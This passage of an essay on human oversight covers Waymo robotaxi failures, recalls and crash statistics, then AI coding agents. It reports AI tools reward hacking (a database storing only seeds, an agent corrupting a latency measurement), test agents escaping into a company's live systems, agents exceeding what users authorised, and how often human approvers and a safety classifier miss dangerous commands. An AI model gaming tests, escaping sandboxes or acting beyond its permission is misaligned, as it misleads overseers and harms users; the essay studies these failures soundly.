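| Stopped school bus | Software update, November 2025 | More illegal passes, including in January and March 2026 |
| Flooded road | Operating restrictions, 20 April 2026 | Cars entered flooded streets, and service paused in two states in May |
| Freeway roadworks | Restrictions in April, software update in June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
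| Officer directing traffic | Software update, September to November 2026 | Too early to tell |

People had anticipated all four conditions. Learner drivers know about school buses, floods, cones and police officers, and Waymo's engineers certainly did too. But the software's model evidently did not represent these conditions well enough to recognise every instance or give each the right priority.

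Remote staff could do little about several of these failures. When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request for help. If it does request help at freeway speed, it travels about 30 metres for every second the answer takes.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers?

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026, it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

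In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and the human crashes from police records. They adjusted the human data for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives most. They counted all crashes regardless of fault.

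In 2024 Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and colleagues, several of them at Waymo, provided a partly separate check by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. They found nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected from human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected. Two is a small number, but even allowing for chance, injury claims probably fell by between 72 and 99 percent. Liability claims mostly reflect crashes that somebody blames on Waymo, so they measure something narrower than Kusano and colleagues did.

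The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. This analysis is more independent of the company, but a falling rate doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers. Raw counts are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California that year, which mostly reflects Waymo's share of the autonomous vehicles on the road.

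There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars usually drive. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Waymo employees made most of the comparisons. Two other limits matter more for judging remote staff as a fallback.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so almost all of the 127 million miles were driven on other roads. Waymo can also take its cars off the road in a flood or a blackout, which keeps some of the hardest miles out of its record, while the human figures include people who drove anyway. Staying off a flooded road is a safety benefit, but it means the comparison doesn't show how well the cars would drive on one.

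The record is also too short to establish whether the fleet has a lower death rate than the average driver. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, with roughly a one-in-five chance of none.

### Safer on average, but failing together

A low crash rate is compatible with what happened in San Francisco, because a rate does not show how failures are distributed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each of 1,000 human drivers has a one-in-1,000 chance of blocking a junction each day, independently of the others. Together they would block about one junction a day on average, and they would block ten or more in a single day about once in 25,000 years.

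Now replace them with 1,000 robotaxis that block junctions only on one day in 10,000, when a shared fault stops them all. The robotaxis block an average of 0.1 junctions a day, a tenth of the human drivers' average. But about once every 27 years, they block 1,000 junctions on the same day.

The harm also grows faster than the number of stalled cars, because an ambulance can go round one, but a hundred may cut off a hospital. If a patient dies because the ambulance came 40 minutes late, none of the comparisons with human drivers would include the death, because it does not count as a crash.

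Waymo's freeway failures show the same clustering. Five of the six incidents in Phoenix happened on one day. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three entered the closure near Burlingame on 5 November. Human drivers make such mistakes too, and sometimes follow each other into them, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, so if one misjudges a row of cones, the next is likely to do the same.

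A regulator should look at the worst hour as well as the average. It could ask a company to show how many requests its staff can answer when every car in a city requests help at once, and what the cars do while they wait. SFCTA says that at a March 2026 hearing on the blackout, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of agents to cars or when it would have more capacity.

### Does each recall narrow the gap?

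Hogan is optimistic in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. He argues that driving is partly a social activity with a million what-ifs, and that the cars will learn to handle them "recall by recall", much as people do. A fleet has an advantage over people because a software update can correct thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a new driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving.

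So far, though, the same kind of failure has come back after the repair in three of the four cases in the table. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. The repairs may still have helped. The fleet grew by nearly half between the recalls of December 2025 and November 2026, so the rate of incidents could have fallen even if the number stayed the same. There were 13 freeway incidents in April and May and 11 from 1 October to 9 November, but without the freeway mileage in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update helped.

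Even if every repair worked perfectly, new conditions would keep turning up. A statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime work, gives a rough idea of how often. If a fleet has driven $N$ miles and has met $f_1$ kinds of troublesome condition exactly once, it will meet new kinds at a rate of about

$$\frac{f_1}{N} \text{ per mile.}$$

Suppose a company's records cover 120 million miles and include 30 kinds of trouble that happened only once (again an invented figure). The company should expect a new kind about every 4 million miles. Waymo's cars were driving more than that every week by February 2026. Most new kinds would be minor, and the rate should fall as the miles accumulate. But the rule depends on future driving resembling past driving, so the old records become a poorer guide when a company moves onto freeways or into a new city.

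A recall therefore narrows the model gap when the company identifies the real cause and the fix works in other places. Software fixed to recognise one arrangement of cones may miss another. Under the DMV's order, Waymo must do more than update its cars before they can return to freeways; it must demonstrate that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

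## Do more capable AI systems change the argument?

The aircraft at Warsaw ran into a gap in its software's model by chance, when the weather produced a landing its designers had not allowed for. AI systems can run into such gaps more systematically. Some now write software by trying one version after another and keeping whichever scores best, and a version can score well because of a gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that one design in 200 would pass its tests only because the requirements or the environment model left something out. An engineer who writes a single program has a 0.5 percent chance of choosing such a design. An optimiser that tries 500 designs at random will find at least one with a probability of

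$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 0.92.$$

An optimiser will keep a flawed design if it gets the best score. AI agents may find such a design much sooner, because they use each test result to decide what to try next.

Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking and stress that it requires no intention to deceive. One of their examples is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of the test environment and into the company's live systems.

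### A database that stored almost nothing

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a tool that uses language models to design, write and test a key-value store for one particular use. A key-value store, the paper's main example, is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. A person describes the requirements, the hardware and the expected traffic, and the tool revises the program over many rounds. In one early run, the tool made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then throughput, the number of operations per second, rose about sixfold.

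The jump surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles read requests. The benchmark used a fixed formula to generate each test value from its key and a 16-byte seed. The program stored only the seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test read it. The answers were right, so the program passed every correctness check.

The data sizes in the team's later experiments show why this was so fast. The experiments used 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, often with a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. A real store has to keep most of those values on a slower disk, but 250 million seeds take up only 4 gigabytes and fit in memory.

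The requirement gap was that nobody had told the tool to keep the values its users supplied. The model gap was that the test values were predictable, whereas people's messages and addresses are not. Fixing either gap alone would leave the other. Random test values would defeat this particular trick, but the requirements would still not mention storage. If a storage requirement were added but the test values stayed the same, the program would break a rule that the tests could not check.

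Liu and colleagues list nine such hacks from four projects. One program stored a single bit per key and made up the values on request, which raised throughput 37-fold. Another gained 17 percent by skipping a step that real stores need but the test did not, because the test keys were consecutive whole numbers. A third returned damaged data in 3 of 675 million reads. Ten audits of its code missed the fault, but a very large automated test caught it.

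The same thing happens with other tasks. In *InferenceBench* (2026), an agent had to speed up the software that runs a language model. It reported a delay of 6.4 nanoseconds per token (a word or part of a word), about the time light takes to travel two metres, because the run had interfered with the measurement. The run still passed the quality check with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the required 121.6.

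A person who knows the subject will question a sixfold gain or a delay of 6.4 nanoseconds, but few people would question a gain of 17 percent. Human surprise is therefore a useful check mainly on hacks whose results are implausibly good.

Hidden tests are another check. *SpecBench* (2026) labels an optimisation as reward hacking if it improves the score the agent can see but not a hidden score. This detects programs fitted too closely to the visible tests, but it fails if the hidden tests have the same gap as the visible ones. For example, the seed-storing program would also have scored excellently on a hidden test that used the same formula for its values.

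### Learning from deployment

Krentsel and colleagues propose a second, outer loop around the process of writing and testing. The inner loop revises the program while the requirements, the environment model and the tests stay fixed, so it cannot repair them. The outer loop starts when evidence, usually from real use, weakens confidence in the program. The people responsible then:

1. Preserve what they need to reproduce the behaviour.
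2. Work out whether the fault is in the program, the requirements, the environment model, the tests or a safeguard.
3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Run the inner loop again.
5. Release the result gradually, with limits on how many people it can affect and a tested way to withdraw it.

For the key-value store, they would add the storage requirement and make the test values unpredictable. They might also add a runtime monitor that compares returned values with the originals, and then try the new version on a small share of users.

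Liu and colleagues give a small example of such a repair. They gave the tool a memory budget of 8 gigabytes for a store. Its first working program used all 8 gigabytes while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing, because nobody had told it to leave room for anything else. After the team added a line about spare capacity, the tool left about 15 percent free.

*StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing AI agents, shows how developers can keep such lessons. Its developers looked for exploits in the code and in 756 trial runs, closed each one they found, and added a test to keep it from coming back. A program that tries every known exploit now averages 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for programs that trade honestly. The low score shows that the old exploits no longer work, but it is little evidence about exploits nobody has found.

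The outer loop is sensible, but it depends on people being able to recognise and survive the failures. Waymo's recalls are a version of it, and three of the four faults came back after the first repair. Smith's missile defence system could not have used the loop for its main purpose, because nobody can release a defence against a nuclear attack gradually. Some failures also take too long to appear. The stores in Liu's experiments never reclaimed old space, because a 30-second test did not fill them. One store dropped data in a situation that, according to a comment in its code, "should be extremely rare".

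Krentsel and colleagues predict that human judgement will become the scarce resource in this work, because a company can buy more computing power and better models, but only certain people have the authority to say what the system is for. They argue for this rather than measure it, though Liu and colleagues found that their own effort moved from writing code to refining specifications and tests.

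One 50-round run of the tool took less than 12 hours and cost $79. The team built stores for 18 specifications, so at 50 rounds each the tool could produce 900 versions. An engineer who spent an hour reviewing each version would need more than 22 working weeks.

### What approval rates can show

Companies that sell coding agents have begun to publish data on how people supervise them. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask permission by default before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests.

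That figure is a poor measure of awareness. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who catches every dangerous command and approves the rest approves 99.9 percent, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100 percent. Even a rejection may reflect taste rather than danger. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, separates users' pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken, which is more informative than a single rate.

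When Claude presented a plan rather than a command, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, similarly found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 percent of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent. People seem to pay attention to goals and leave most of the steps to the agent.

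Supervision also changes with experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted nearly twice as often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, though The Decoder describes this as not much more often.

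Perhaps experienced users have learned when to step in. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Interruptions show only the problems people noticed, so we can't tell from either explanation how many they missed.

Finding that out requires a staged test, and Anthropic commissioned one with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know the study was measuring their response to it. The same commands went to auto mode's classifier, an AI model that decides which actions to block. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the testers' decisions overlapped with the classifier's.

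| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The classifier's rate stayed flat over a session, but the testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which is another example of the out-of-the-loop problem.

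Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

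The test probably makes people look worse than they are in real work, because the testers were not using their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that performed best. The test used dangerous commands chosen in advance, so it shows little about dangers nobody had listed. Still, 13.6 percent is so low that a per-command approval step is hard to defend as a main safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

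### The case for letting a machine watch

The colleague who noticed the toolbox outside the walk-in oven used general knowledge that nobody had programmed into the controller. A general-purpose AI model connected to a camera might now do the same, because training on large amounts of text and images often enables such models to interpret objects and events that no rule mentions. The model could also watch the oven all day, while the colleague only happened to walk past.

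More capable AI systems are a serious challenge to the claim that some situations must be left to a person. Nobody can certify that an AI model will understand every situation, but the same is true of a person. If designers need something with broad knowledge to handle situations the specification left out, the choice between a person and a machine depends on which handles them better.

Robotics provides some evidence that AI systems can cope with altered conditions. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system in which a coding agent writes a robot's program, examines what went wrong and repairs it. On simulated handling tasks with altered conditions, success rose from 14 to 62 percent when the agent had detailed records of each attempt and a library of earlier fixes. Adding a search over possible programs raised success by another 10 percentage points. Systems of this kind have reportedly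 succeeded much more often on such tasks than neural networks that learn movements directly from demonstrations.

However, the experimenters chose the alterations, and the agent could run its program again after a failure. A robot that misses the handle of a pot can try again, but a car that has driven into deep water may not be able to. The agent must also detect its failures, and models that judge robot videos are still unreliable at this.

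Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars use a version of Google's Gemini model, trained further on driving, to help interpret rare scenes. Its example was a burning vehicle on the road, where a car should take another route even if there is room to pass. Designers used to need a person for that kind of judgement. But Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes in 2026, so the model was not enough to prevent such errors. The company has not published how the model interpreted those scenes.

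A 2025 test by Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues suggests one way such models could fail. They asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes, sometimes with damaged images or no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers anyway, apparently based on general knowledge of roads rather than on the scene. In Endsley's terms, they could appear to comprehend a scene without perceiving it. Newer models may well do better, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model has detected the hazard.

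### Are two better than one?

A designer could also use both a person and an AI system instead of choosing between them. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared how well people and AI did together with how well each did alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

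The result depended on who was better to begin with.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People were better than the AI with the birds and could often tell when to use its advice. They were worse than the AI with the reviews and overruled it too often when it was right. Across the experiments, too, combinations of people and AI gained when people were better alone and lost when AI was better alone. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, also showed signs of gains, but only about a tenth of the results came from them.

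Later medical trials had mixed results. In one that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in late 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors. In the team's 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

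If AI systems continue to improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and letting a person make the final decision will more often lower the average score. This is the strongest empirical argument for taking people out of routine decisions. It applies less well to unanticipated conditions, because the experiments used tasks with known answers and averaged over many ordinary cases. A supervisor could lower that average slightly and still prevent a disaster in a case unlike any in the sample. We cannot tell from the meta-analysis how often that happens.

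How designers combine human and AI judgment also matters. In most of these experiments, people received the AI's advice and made the final decision. If either one can stop an action, a careless supervisor cannot override the machine's warning. In the permission test, this rule would have caught slightly more harmful commands than the classifier alone, but it would also have blocked every harmless command that either one rejected.

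### When the reviewers make the same mistakes

Companies can also use one AI model to check another, which is much cheaper than human review. Krentsel and colleagues accept that this catches many ordinary defects, but doubt that adding reviewers will find the gaps in the specification. A reviewer who works from the same requirements and tests starts with the same assumptions. Ten reviewers could confirm that the key-value store returned the right values without learning from the requirements or tests that customers expect it to store arbitrary data.

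AI models may share mistakes even when they come from different companies. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors.

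The 60 percent figure comes from exam-style questions, so it does not carry over directly to safety reviews. People share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same profession. A human reviewer helps most when they know something the models were never given, such as how a customer uses the product. The permission test suggests that someone who reads the same code less patiently than the models adds little.

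### Who has the authority to decide?

Even an AI system that understands a situation perfectly may not know what the people responsible want. For the store that skipped a step because the keys were consecutive numbers, an AI reviewer could work out exactly what the program did and when it would fail. But it could not tell from the code whether the shortcut was a hack, because that depended on whether the customer's keys would always be consecutive. If they always will be, the shortcut is a sensible optimisation. Otherwise, the store will eventually return the wrong data. Liu and colleagues say that if the optimisation is legitimate, the specification should state that the keys are consecutive.

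Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides evidence that this difference causes errors in practice. The company tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

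*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than the 17 percent Anthropic reported.

People can grant authority to an automated system in advance, so a person need not be present at every decision just to authorize it. The Air Force already lets Auto GCAS take the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, and an oven's owner could likewise authorize a camera model to cut the power whenever it detects someone inside. But somebody still has to write the requirement that defines this authority. If the oven is in a hospital kitchen, the owner may not have considered whether the model should also cut the power to a neighbouring ward. A broad instruction such as "do whatever I would want" avoids listing such cases, but the model then has to predict the owner's wishes in a case the owner has never thought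 about.

Calling the owner works only if there is time and the model detects that it should ask. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that agents look for cases where two reasonable readings of the requirements lead to different actions, and ask about them before deployment. A person could then answer without having to keep up with the machine. The agent could also show the consequences of each reading and ask for the person's opinion before revealing its recommendation, so that the person does not simply agree with it.

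This applies human attention to plans and goals, where the data suggest people use it best, rather than to each command. It still requires people who know the subject. In the study of 400,000 sessions, users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts in the task recovered to a confirmed success in 15 percent of the sessions that had run into trouble, compared with 4 percent for novices. The ratings come from a model reading the transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. If the difference is real, though, a company that hands all the routine work to agents will need some other way to train the people who answer the agents' questions.

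When nobody is available to answer, Krentsel and colleagues would restrict the agent to actions it can undo. A coding agent can often do this by working on a copy of the project, but a car in traffic or an aircraft on final approach doesn't have that option, and its position changes even while it waits for an answer.
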